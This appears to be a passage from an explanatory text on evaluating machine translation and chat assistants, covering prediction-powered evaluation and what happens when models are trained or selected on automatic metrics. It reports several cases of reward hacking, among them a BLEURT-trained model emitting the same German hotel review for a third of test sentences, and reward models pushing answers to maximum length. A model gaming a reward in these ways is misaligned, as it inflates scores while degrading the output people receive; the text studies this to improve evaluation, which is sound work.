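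Evaluators have to settle the items, their weights and the rule for partial credit before anyone sees the outputs. Otherwise, they could choose items that suit a system they favour. Weights matter because, if five items count equally, a report that misses one scores 0.8 whether that item is essential or minor. A checklist also can't detect faults that its items don't cover, so a report could describe two activities and name its visitors but still be dull or contradict itself.

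### Comparing sets of texts

The methods so far score one output at a time, whereas distributional measures compare a set of outputs with a set of human texts. MAUVE, for example, turns each text into a vector with a language model, groups similar vectors, and compares how the two sets are spread over the groups.

A simpler measure of the same kind shows the effect on the traffic example. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the human and system shares of each answer, so 0 means identical shares and 1 means no overlap.

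| System | Average reference score | Distance from human shares |
|---|---|---|
| Same 60/30/10 mix as people | 0.46 | 0 |
| Always "too many cars" | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| Cars 80%, nonsense 20% | 0.48 | 0.4 |

The system whose answers vary as people's do now ranks first. But the measure doesn't distinguish the system that merely repeats itself from the one that writes nonsense a fifth of the time. MAUVE measures both outputs unlike anything people write and human texts unlike any output, but it also combines the two kinds of mismatch into one number.

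To use such a measure, researchers have to fix the human sample, the model that produces the vectors, the number of groups, and the number and length of the texts. The score describes the whole set of answers, so it can't identify a bad one. If the score is calculated without the questions, shuffling the answers among them doesn't change it. The score also depends on similarity to human writing, so a system that makes fewer mistakes than people do will lose points for it.

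Gupta and colleagues avoided the shuffling problem by comparing several outputs with several references for the same conversation. For each reference, they took the similarity of the closest output, then averaged over the references. A chatbot that repeats the same reply will match few references. With BLEU-2 as the similarity metric, this score correlated at 0.21 with people's ratings of how varied the replies were. Measures that only compared a chatbot's replies with one another had correlations around zero or below, partly because people gave no credit for varied but inappropriate replies.

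### Using a weak metric to save human ratings

A metric can be useful without replacing human raters. In prediction-powered evaluation, the metric scores every output, people rate a small random sample, and the two sets of scores are combined to estimate how people would have rated all the outputs.

Suppose two assistants, A and B, each answer 1,000 requests. People rate both answers to 100 randomly chosen requests, and A leads by 2 points on average. On the same requests, the metric puts A ahead by 5 points, but on the other 900 it puts A ahead by only 4. The rated requests therefore seem to have suited A a little better than the rest did, so the human result is probably slightly too favourable to A. The correction is:

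estimated lead = human lead − *λ* × (metric lead on rated requests − metric lead on the others)

The multiplier *λ* converts metric points into rating points, and its best value depends on how closely metric scores and ratings correlate. If *λ* is 0.5, the estimate is 2 − 0.5 × (5 − 4) = 1.5 points. A metric that unfairly adds 50 points to each of A's answers would give the same result, because the 50 points appear in both averages and cancel. If the metric gives typical answers extra points, those also cancel, apart from chance, as long as people rate a random sample.

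The saving depends on the correlation *ρ* between two differences: how much better people rate A's answer than B's, and how much higher the metric scores it. With *L* rated requests and *U* unrated ones, the correction reduces the variance of the estimate by this share:

reduction in variance = *U*/(*L* + *U*) × *ρ*²

With 100 rated and 900 unrated requests, a correlation of 0.5 gives a reduction of 0.9 × 0.25, or 22.5%. The table shows the largest possible reduction, however many unrated requests are used.

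| Correlation | Largest reduction in variance | Confidence interval narrower by | Ratings needed instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 2% | 96 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 5% | 91 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% | 75 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 29% | 51 |

Because the formula squares the correlation, weak metrics barely reduce the number of ratings needed. BLEU-2 with five references has a correlation of 0.29 on DailyDialog. If that correlation also held for differences between two chatbots, using the metric would reduce the number of ratings needed by about 8%.

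*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) tests the method on six sets of translations from WMT, each with human ratings for more than 1,000 source texts. Gao, Sicilia and Shi treated the full set of ratings as the truth, then repeatedly drew small samples to see how close the estimates came. The 95% confidence intervals from the prompted metric GEMBA alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Correcting GEMBA with a sample of human ratings raised this to close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

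The table shows the average share of human ratings that each metric could save in two of the datasets. The versions of MetricX and COMET differ between the years.

| Metric | English–German, 2022 | English–Chinese, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 15.5% | 6.1% |
| COMET | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| CometKiwi | 10.1% | 18.6% |
| BERTScore | 3.3% | 11.3% |
| chrF | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| BLEU | 1.3% | 0.3% |

These savings are modest even for the best metrics. A metric ordinarily correlates with ratings partly because it can tell easy texts from hard ones, which doesn't help when both systems translate the same text. Across metrics and pairs of systems, the average correlation was 0.27 to 0.43 for the scores of single systems, depending on the dataset, but only 0.17 to 0.25 for the differences between two systems' scores. Giving the two systems different texts would still be a mistake, because it would make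 the comparison noisier overall.

A metric that ranks systems well may not save many human ratings. For English–German, the 2020 version of COMET was the best of 31 metrics at ranking systems by soft pairwise accuracy, but only tenth by the number of ratings it could save. The saving depends on how well a metric scores single outputs, and the language-model judges of open-ended answers were weak at this in 2025. Anyone planning to use such a judge can estimate its saving from a small pilot with human ratings.

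The standard significance test can give too many false positives when samples are very small. In simulations with 20 rated inputs and no real difference between the systems, it showed a significant difference in up to 12.3% of trials instead of the intended 5%. The rate stayed close to 5% with a permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the score differences at random.

Gao and colleagues tested only translation, though the formula doesn't depend on the task. The method estimates the average rating the raters would have given, so it reproduces any bias they share. It can't correct the score of a single output, and the correction applies only to the systems whose outputs people rated. If developers later tune one of those systems to raise its metric score, the relation between the metric and human ratings may change, so they will need new ratings of its outputs.

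## What happens when translation systems are optimised for a metric

Developers can raise a translation system's metric score by training the model on the metric, or by generating many translations and keeping the one that scores highest. Sometimes people also prefer the result, but sometimes the translations get worse as the score rises. In one experiment, the model often stopped translating altogether.

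### Training a model on its score

Ordinary training raises the probability that a model gives to the reference translation. Minimum risk training works on the model's own translations instead. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used it to find out what each metric teaches a model. For a source sentence *x* with reference *r*, the training makes this sum as small as possible:

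risk = Σ *P*(*y* | *x*) × Δ(*y*, *r*)

Here *y* is a candidate translation, *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives it, and Δ is a penalty that shrinks as the metric score grows, such as 1 minus the score. The list of possible translations is endless, so Yan and colleagues used 12 candidates per sentence.

Suppose a system gives three candidate translations probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the metric scores them 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3. The expected score is 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.60, so the risk, which is one minus the expected score, is 0.40. Training moves probability from the third candidate to the second, regardless of why the second scored well. If the probabilities become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the expected score rises to 0.65.

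Reinforcement learning follows the same principle. GRPO, a common version, samples a group of outputs for each input and makes those with an above-average reward more likely. *Translation with Thought* (2026) calculates the reward by adding a quality score between 0 and 1 to a format score, which is 1 if the output has the required layout and −1 if it doesn't. A perfect translation in the wrong layout therefore gets 0, less than a terrible one in the right layout. For the quality score, the paper tries BLEU, COMET, CometKiwi, and BLEU combined with each of the other two.

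### Choosing among finished translations

Minimum Bayes risk decoding leaves the model as it is. The system samples *N* translations of a sentence and outputs the one that is most similar, on average, to the others:

average similarity of *y* = Σ *u*(*y*, *y*′) / (*N* − 1)

The sum runs over the other candidates *y*′, and *u* is the metric, with *y*′ as the reference. The model's samples are meant to stand in for missing human references.

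Take three candidates from the earlier example of the committee and its plan, with the crude word count as the metric:

| Candidate | Similarity to 1 | Similarity to 2 | Similarity to 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The committee did not approve the plan | – | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 2. The committee did approve the plan | 0.92 | – | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 3. The panel rejected the proposal | 0.33 | 0.36 | – | 0.35 |

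The system outputs the second candidate, the only false one, because it is a word shorter than the first and so matches the third slightly better. With a metric that compared meanings correctly, the system would choose the first or the third. The method still protects against rare, unrelated outputs, since a sentence about something else would have little in common with the other candidates.

Even with a perfect metric, a system's score can rise without its quality improving. In the traffic example, suppose a model gives the same mix of answers as people. With enough samples, minimum bayes risk decoding makes it output "too many cars" every time, which raises its score from 0.46 to 0.60 without making its answers any better. Minimum risk training also favours always giving that answer. If the model gives the three answers with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, its expected score is 0.6*a* +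 0.3*b* + 0.1*c*, which is highest when *a* is 1.

A simpler form of selection scores each candidate translation with a reference-free metric and keeps the one with the highest score. The Kazakh translations that came out in Russian were chosen this way.

### A better system with a lower BLEU score

Developers also optimise for a metric by hand, keeping the design changes that raise the score and dropping the rest. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, developed two English–German systems this way from the same components. They used BLEU with standard references for one system, and BLEU with references that linguists had paraphrased as much as possible for the other. Professional linguists then rated both systems' translations of 1,000 new sentences.

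| Measure | Tuned to standard references | Tuned to paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, standard references | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, paraphrased references | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Human rating of quality, out of 6 | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

People clearly preferred the system that scored 5.2 points lower on standard BLEU, so a team choosing by that metric would have rejected it.

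The two systems began to differ late in development. Averaging the predictions of four models raised standard BLEU by 2.5 points but lowered the paraphrased score by 0.3, so only the first system used it. Freitag and colleagues suspect that averaging favours common wording because it promotes phrases that all four models agree on. The last step re-ranked 50 candidate translations of each sentence, using weights tuned to each system's target score. In the second system, this lowered standard BLEU by 1.3 points.

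Freitag and colleagues had considered whether tuning a system to paraphrased references would reward poor translations. The human ratings showed no sign of this. But paraphrasing may not explain the whole difference between the two systems, because many of the first system's development sentences were originally German, while all of the second's were originally English.

### One hotel review for every sentence

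Yan and colleagues trained ordinary models to translate in both directions between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish. They then trained the models further to optimise one metric at a time and measured how the other metrics changed. The table shows the percentage changes for English–German when the optimised metric peaked. UniTE is another learned metric, used here in the version that compares the output with the reference. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

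| Metric used in training | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BERTScore | +1 | +1 | +5 | +4 |
| BLEURT | −100 | +15 | −435 | −423 |
| COMET | −15 | +2 | +13 | +11 |
| UniTE | −32 | 0 | +3 | +19 |

Training on BLEU changed nothing, probably because the team had already used BLEU to select the starting model. After training on BLEURT, the model often produced a garbled German hotel review that praised the location and the helpful staff, whatever the English sentence was about. Two versions of this review, which differ by one capital letter, made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. The review gets a BLEURT score of 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

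The training texts contained many hotel reviews, so the model could easily produce one, and BLEURT's high score then reinforced that output. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT's own training data had a similar bias. BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, had a different weakness. A German–English model trained to maximise BARTScore repeatedly produced long strings of "Mallorca!", perhaps because repeated simple words are easy to predict.

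Training on BLEURT did no such damage in the three directions into English, where COMET and UniTE scores rose along with BLEURT scores. Evidently, a metric that is safe to train on in one language can fail in another.

The COMET result is harder to interpret. BLEU fell by 15% while UniTE rose by 11%, and Yan and colleagues think that the translations may have moved closer to the references in meaning but further from them in wording. This is plausible, since the system that people preferred in 2020 also had a BLEU score about 12% lower than its rival's. But COMET and UniTE both build on the pretrained network XLM-RoBERTa and might make some of the same errors, so only human ratings could settle whether the translations had improved.

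### Reinforcement learning and WMT's two rankings

In 2025 WMT published an automatic ranking of translation systems before the official human one, so we can check what happened to systems tuned on metrics. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) call the automatic score AutoRank in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. For most languages it averages five metrics: GEMBA with GPT-4.1 as the judge, GEMBA with Command A, MetricX-24, XCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL. The best system gets 1, the worst gets the total number of systems, and the others fall in between according to their metric scores.

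The preliminary report warns that the ranking could favour systems that re-rank their outputs or use minimum Bayes risk decoding. It cites Kovacs and colleagues (2024) to support the claim that optimising for a metric can inflate scores beyond a model's true capabilities.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, came first on AutoRank in every translation direction that people later evaluated except English–Bhojpuri. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers trained it by GRPO with a reward based on XCOMET-XXL and on GEMBA with DeepSeek V3. Three of AutoRank's five metrics are therefore closely related to this reward.

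The table compares the two rankings for six translation directions from English. Shy-hunyuan-MT had an AutoRank of 1 in all six. A range such as 2–4 means the ratings didn't clearly separate the systems in those places. The human reference is ranked as if it were a system.

| Into | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human rank | Gemini 2.5 Pro, AutoRank | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human rank | GPT-4.1, AutoRank | GPT-4.1, human rank |
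|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1–4 | 4.4 | 1–4 | 4.5 | 1–4 |
| Czech | 2 | 3.4 | 1 | 4.0 | 7–9 |
| Chinese | 2–4 | 4.0 | 6–11 | 4.7 | 5–10 |
| Estonian | 5–6 | 2.5 | 2 | 3.0 | 3–4 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 2.5 | 2–4 | 2.9 | 5–6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 5.8 | 4 | 6.7 | 2 |

Of the 16 directions with human ratings, Shy-hunyuan-MT shared first place only for Italian and Korean. AutoRank clearly overrated it, but it was still a good system. In 10 directions it was the best of the small open models that formed WMT's "constrained" category, and people rated it above GPT-4.1 for Czech and Chinese. We don't know whether reinforcement learning made it better or worse, because people didn't rate the same model without that training.

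Egyptian Arabic is a special case, because raters gave scores near zero to the many systems that wrote standard Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT averaged 3.2 out of 100, while GPT-4.1 averaged 77.0. Some general-purpose models also averaged below 10, so tuning on metrics can't be the only cause of the low scores. But training on a metric that ignores the dialect doesn't reward a model for getting it right.

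Command A and CommandA-WMT, a version entered in the competition, come closer to a before-and-after comparison. People rated both in eight translation directions. Whatever the adaptation involved, CommandA-WMT had the better AutoRank in all eight and the higher human score in six, including gains of 6.2 points for English–Czech and about 2.3 points in three others. Its human score was 1.2 points lower for Czech–German, and for Egyptian Arabic it fell from 74.0 to 34.6.

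The organisers also used AutoRank to help choose which systems people would rate. They first took the eight best constrained systems, then filled the remaining places from the top of the AutoRank list. For Egyptian Arabic, Command A was fifteenth on the list and got one of the last places in the human evaluation, where people ranked it second among the machine systems. The next system on the list, AyaExpanse-32B, got no human ratings, so its automatic rank became its official result.

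Reinforcement learning isn't always necessary for a high score. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) compares a 2025 system trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a newer model trained only on examples. On the 2025 terminology test, the newer model used 94.0% of the prescribed terms correctly, compared with 91.3% for the older one. Its chrF score was also higher, at 69.4 compared with 67.3. The models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The comparison also used no human ratings.

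### Removing the metric-tuned systems

A system tuned on a metric also makes the metric look worse at ranking, because the metric places that system too high. COMET-22 did better in 2025 when such systems were excluded, which suggests that they account for part of its poor showing that year. Lavie and colleagues made the same comparison for the other metrics, keeping mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. The table shows the metrics' system-level agreement with people.

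| Metric | All systems | Without likely metric-tuned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Output-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| MetricX, with reference | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

BLEU and chrF hardly changed because few developers now train on them, so there was little exploitation to remove. They could still be easy to exploit.

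The output-only sentinel shows the largest gain in the table, though developers have little reason to train on it. It uses the same kind of network as COMET-22, so translations tuned to COMET may also score higher on it. But the smaller test also contained different kinds of systems, which might have been easier for trained metrics to rank. Removing the same number of small specialised systems that nobody had tuned on a metric would help separate the two explanations.

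### Other metrics, mixtures and human checks

Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to compare versions of a system using any metric that played a part in its training. Other metrics may also be too similar to the training metric to provide an independent check. In the 2023 experiment, checking with UniTE would have confirmed the gain from training on COMET, and XCOMET-XL is a smaller version of XCOMET-XXL, which is part of Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward.

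chrF is less closely related, but the 2025 results for it are mixed. AutoRank used only a version of chrF for Bhojpuri and Maasai, because the learned metrics were untested there. For Bhojpuri it placed Shy-hunyuan-MT well down the list, and people placed it last. For Maasai it placed the system first, while people placed it sixth, with 4.8 points out of 100.

Language-model judges are another option. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) used one because the human results weren't out yet. The judge scored translation quality separately from instruction following, which included whether the output was in the right language. Checking the language addresses a known failure of reference-free metrics, but judges can also be biased. In *Hy-MT3*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one of the two judges behind the main score. When it reasoned before translating, its own translations got the highest average, 94.09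 against 91.84 for Claude Opus 5.5. With a judge from OpenAI, Claude led by 83.25 to 82.68. DeepSeek may have favoured its own translations, though the two scoring procedures also differed in other ways.

Combining metrics can block an exploit that works on only one of them. The hotel review scores about 0.87 on BLEURT but 0 on BLEU, for an average of 0.44. A genuine translation that scored 0.75 and 0.30 would average 0.53 and so rank higher. Yan and colleagues report that combining metrics, or adding the ordinary training objective, made training more robust and improved the translations.

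Combining metrics doesn't help when most of them share a weakness. For Egyptian Arabic, both GEMBA judges in AutoRank rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 above Shy-hunyuan-MT, as people did. All three trained metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT above the other two, and they outweighed the judges in the average. One judge was GPT-4.1 itself, but the other, Command A, agreed with it. The organisers had included GEMBA partly to reduce the bias towards systems that re-rank their outputs, but some participants had used GEMBA as a reward.

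For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every submission except obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking. Developers can't run a human evaluation after every change, but they can read a sample of outputs. About 36% of the outputs of the model trained on BLEURT were copies of the hotel review, so ten random outputs would have about a 99% chance of including at least one. Rarer errors require much larger samples. If a tuned system drops the word "not" in one translation out of 200, someone would have to check about 600 translations against their sources for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

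## Training assistants on similarity to a reference answer

Developers who train a chat assistant by reinforcement learning often use a reward model, a neural network trained on many human choices between answers. Collecting one good answer to each prompt and rewarding the assistant for similarity to it would be much cheaper. In 2025, this approach improved some small assistants nearly as much as a reward model did, even though it measured similarity with BLEU, one of the crudest metrics available, and experience with translation suggested it could go badly wrong. The result is less surprising given that the training method only compares answers to the same prompt.

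### From scores to advantages

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind Shy-hunyuan-MT, scores several of a model's responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), which uses groups of eight, gives the formula for a response's advantage. This number determines how strongly training raises or lowers the response's probability:

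advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation in the group + *δ*)

Here *δ* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Another term usually penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. Every word of a response gets the same advantage, so training on a good response with one bad sentence reinforces that sentence too.

Suppose four responses get BLEU scores of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15. Their average is 0.20 and their standard deviation is 0.061.

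| Response | Reward | Reward plus 0.5 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.80 | +1.63 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.65 | −0.82 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.65 | −0.82 |

Adding 0.5 to the reward for every response to a prompt also adds 0.5 to their average, so the advantages stay the same. A low human score is therefore harmless in itself. If a competent person would get only 0.3 on a prompt, training works exactly as it would with a metric that scored every response 0.5 higher and gave that person 0.8. A high floor score is also harmless, as long as it raises the score of every response to the prompt equally. The metric does need to give better responses higher scores than worse responses to the same prompt.

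However, dividing by the spread magnifies small differences that probably mean nothing. Rewards of 0.2010, 0.2000, 0.1995 and 0.1995 give almost the same advantages as those in the table. The advantages are all zero only if the rewards are identical. If four responses are equally good but the metric scores one slightly higher for its wording, training reinforces that wording as strongly as it would a real improvement. Random errors of this kind cancel out over many prompts, but a consistent bias towards, say, longer answers does not.

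Some methods add the reference to the group. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) tries this with BLEU as the reward. In the example above, the reference would score 1 and raise the average to 0.36. Even response A would then have a negative advantage, −0.18, while the reference would have +1.97. Before any further weighting, training would push the model away from all four of its own responses and towards the reference. The level of the scores now matters, because the reference scores 1 however low the others are. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) also adds the reference to the group, but uses a different reward, to penalise trivial answers.

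### How often BLEU picks the answer that users preferred

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, first checked whether BLEU ranks responses as people do. They took 889 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models and choose the better one, and left out ties. These requests had no reference answers, so the team had other language models write them. The table shows how often each method picked the answer the user had preferred, which guessing would do half the time.

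| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always pick the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

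The paper gives both figures for the larger reward model. With 889 requests, each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the order of the last few rows is uncertain. BLEU with a reference from a very weak model did worse than picking the longer answer.

In one case, a user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better of two answers had a heading for each language and gave the figure of 6.1 billion, as the reference did. It scored 0.18, and the worse one scored 0.10. Both scores are very low, but they are in the right order, which is enough for GRPO.

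These results are far better than those for chat replies in 2016, probably partly because the tests differ. The earlier metrics ranked short replies across different conversations, where a suitable reply might share no words with the reference. Chatbot Arena requests often call for particular facts or a particular format, and the answers are long enough to share many phrases with the reference. The references may also have been much better than the answers being compared, since the dataset dates from 2023 and the strongest reference models from 2025. This advantage would shrink for an assistant already as good as the model that writes its references.

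Length explains some of the differences between reference models. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were used to score, and Claude's were 1.6 times as long. The more a model's references differed in length from the answers, the less BLEU agreed with users (correlation −0.78). BLEU's brevity penalty favours longer answers when the reference is long, but neither the penalty nor the n-gram matches alone performed nearly as well as the full metric. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score, after putting both on the same scale, worked better than either alone, so the two probably measure different qualities.

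Chang and colleagues tested BLEU on 18,219 requests with one reference each. It came closest to the reward models on writing and code, and did worst on mathematics and reasoning. In mathematics, a correct result can take many forms. If the reference is "The answer is 1/2", the wrong answer "The answer is 1/3" shares most of its words, while the correct answer "It equals 0.5" shares none.

### Training with BLEU as the reward

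The team then trained three small models. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B had not yet received their developer's chat training. Llama-3.1-8B handled chat requests so poorly that the team first gave it ordinary training on a pool of 50,000 examples, most of them writing tasks. From the same pool, the team chose the 5,000 prompts on which a model's own answers had the lowest BLEU scores. People had written 45% of the pool's references, and models such as ChatGPT had written the rest.

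For comparison, the team ran GRPO with the smaller reward model and with random numbers as rewards. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the reference word by word. The table gives the average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
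| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| The developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Random rewards had little effect on the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the gains from BLEU did not come from GRPO alone. For Qwen2.5-7B, training with BLEU came within 1.3 points of training with the reward model. A fast implementation of BLEU also scores answers about 48 times as quickly as the reward model.

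The comparison with supervised fine-tuning depends on how long the fine-tuning runs. A single pass over the 5,000 prompts takes far fewer training steps than GRPO. When supervised fine-tuning ran for the same number of steps, it did slightly better than GRPO with a BLEU reward on Qwen2.5-7B and clearly better on Qwen2.5-3B. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair. Still, these results don't show that, for a developer who already has good references, rewarding similarity to them works better than fine-tuning on them directly.

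Training on harder prompts worked better. In a smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, training on the 1,000 hardest prompts gave an average of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for 1,000 random prompts and 33.4 for 1,000 easy ones, which was slightly below the score without training. This is probably because answers to easy prompts are already close to the reference, so the remaining differences are mostly in wording, and GRPO magnifies them.

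The choice of references mattered as much. On the 1,000 hardest prompts, training with Claude's references gave 42.4 and training with Gemini's only 34.6, although BLEU with Gemini's references had agreed with users almost 70% of the time. The training run cut answers off at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Gemini's references averaged 670, so the brevity penalty may have rewarded the model mainly for writing more. Using five references together gave 44.2, no better than the 45.3 from the original references alone. Better agreement with users did not guarantee better training either. The combination of BLEU and the reward model had agreed with users best, but training with it gave 43.9. Except for the Gemini result, these differences are small enough that repeated runs might reorder the methods.

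### Checking the result with people and with facts

The language model GPT-4.1 mini was the judge on all four benchmarks. More than a quarter of the prompts in the pool came from a collection of conversations with GPT-4, so the judge and some of the references came from the same company and may share a style. This could have favoured both BLEU and supervised fine-tuning over the reward model.

Chang and colleagues therefore had two people compare 120 pairs of answers from the two GRPO-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. One rated the BLEU-trained version's answer as better or tied in 67.5% of the pairs. The other did so in 52.5% and preferred the reward-model-trained version's answer in the remaining 47.5%. Both people were co-authors of the paper, but they had not set up the test and did not know which model had written which answer. When both had a preference, their chance-corrected agreement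 was only 0.34. The result rules out an obvious collapse like the hotel review in translation, but it can't show that the two models are equally good.

The evidence on factual accuracy is more favourable to BLEU. The program VeriScore split each answer into claims and checked them against web searches. Its score combines the share of claims that were supported with whether the answer contained enough supported claims.

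| Questions | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA, current facts | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact, long factual answers | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians, history | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The BLEU-trained model had the highest share of supported claims on all three sets. On FreshQA, its share was 63.9%, compared with 56.0% for the version trained with the reward model, which wrote answers almost twice as long. BLEU gives credit for matching the correct names and numbers in a reference, so it is plausible that training on it increases accuracy.

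VeriScore doesn't check whether an answer is right. When asked the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model answered with Kane Tanaka and said she was still alive in October 2023, though she had died in 2022. VeriScore rejected the claim that she was alive but accepted many harmless ones, such as that she had lived through the First World War. It also accepted that she "lived through the Great Depression" but rejected that she "has lived through the Great Depression".

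### Trained similarity scorers

A scorer trained on human ratings might give high scores to good answers that share few words with the reference. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* introduces PrefBERT, a small network trained on 19,000 rated answers to predict a rating from a reference and an answer. The paper uses it as a GRPO reward to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an already chat-trained model, on a mixture of Reddit questions and general instructions. The table shows how often GPT-4 and human raters gave the resulting answers at least 4 out of 5.

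| Reward or training | GPT-4 | People | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 37.8% | 194 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.1% | 13.4% | 146 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.7% | 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 47.9% | 41.5% | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 70.7% | 51.0% | 258 |
| Reward model without a reference | 71.6% | 31.7% | 710 |

GPT-4 judged the reward model the best choice, but human raters found that it made the answers worse. It had rewarded length, and after 60 training steps the model being trained was writing as much as the limit allowed. A comparison judged only by GPT-4 would not have shown this, which is a reason to be careful with the benchmark scores for BLEU too. The human raters were again authors of the paper. They didn't know which model had written which answer, and they rated answers to only 150 prompts.

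ROUGE-L and BERTScore did much less for this model than BLEU did for the models in *BLEUBERI*. Unlike those models, this one had already learned to follow instructions through chat training. The prompts were not selected for difficulty, and some of the references were casual Reddit answers. The paper suggests that the two metrics gave too weak a signal, citing a rise of only 0.05 in the ROUGE-L reward during training. But GRPO rescales small differences in reward, so a small rise doesn't by itself mean a weak signal. More likely, many of the reward differences between answers were noise.

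Poor references did the most damage in supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model sometimes replied "I don't know" or avoided the question, as Reddit users do. A similarity reward carries less of this risk because it only scores answers that the model itself writes. If none of the answers in a group resembles the bad reference, the model can't learn to copy it from that group.

### How probable the model finds the reference

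Training can also reward reasoning without comparing texts. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and the training program then replaces the answer with the reference and calculates the probability the model assigns to it after that reasoning. If the reasoning has led in the right direction, the reference should be more probable. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) presents VeriFree, which uses the probability of the whole reference, while *RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the reference's tokens.

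Suppose a reference has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The probability of the whole reference is their product, 0.36, and their average is 0.73. If a reference has 200 tokens at 0.9 each, the average is 0.9, but the product is less than one in a billion. A third option is the logarithm of the product, which remains usable for long references because it is −21 for this one, compared with −1.0 for the short one.

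*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares these rewards on school mathematics problems, which have short answers, and on long mathematical proofs. For the proofs, it measures perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the reference a higher probability. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

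| Training | Problems solved | Perplexity on proofs | Tokens of reasoning on proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 3.62 | 474 |
| Reward 1 if the answer is right, else 0 | 42.7% | – | – |
| Probability | 44.2% | 3.62 | 470 |
| Average token probability | 44.0% | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 3.04 | 9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 14.4% | 3.04 | 5 |

On short answers, all three rewards matched or slightly beat a direct check of the answer. On proofs, the model learned nothing from the plain probability because it was always close to zero, and the team subtracted the group's average reward without dividing by the spread, which would have scaled up the small differences. The log-probability worked only as well as supervised fine-tuning, and the model almost stopped reasoning. When the team forced the model to keep reasoning, its results got worse.

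Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no complete explanation. In the untrained model, longer reasoning was associated with a lower probability of the reference, so training at first favoured short reasoning. On the short problems, the reasoning later became longer again. They note that an earlier study reported better results than supervised fine-tuning on long answers, after roughly ten times as much training. Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts one particular proof, so these results don't show which model writes the best proofs.

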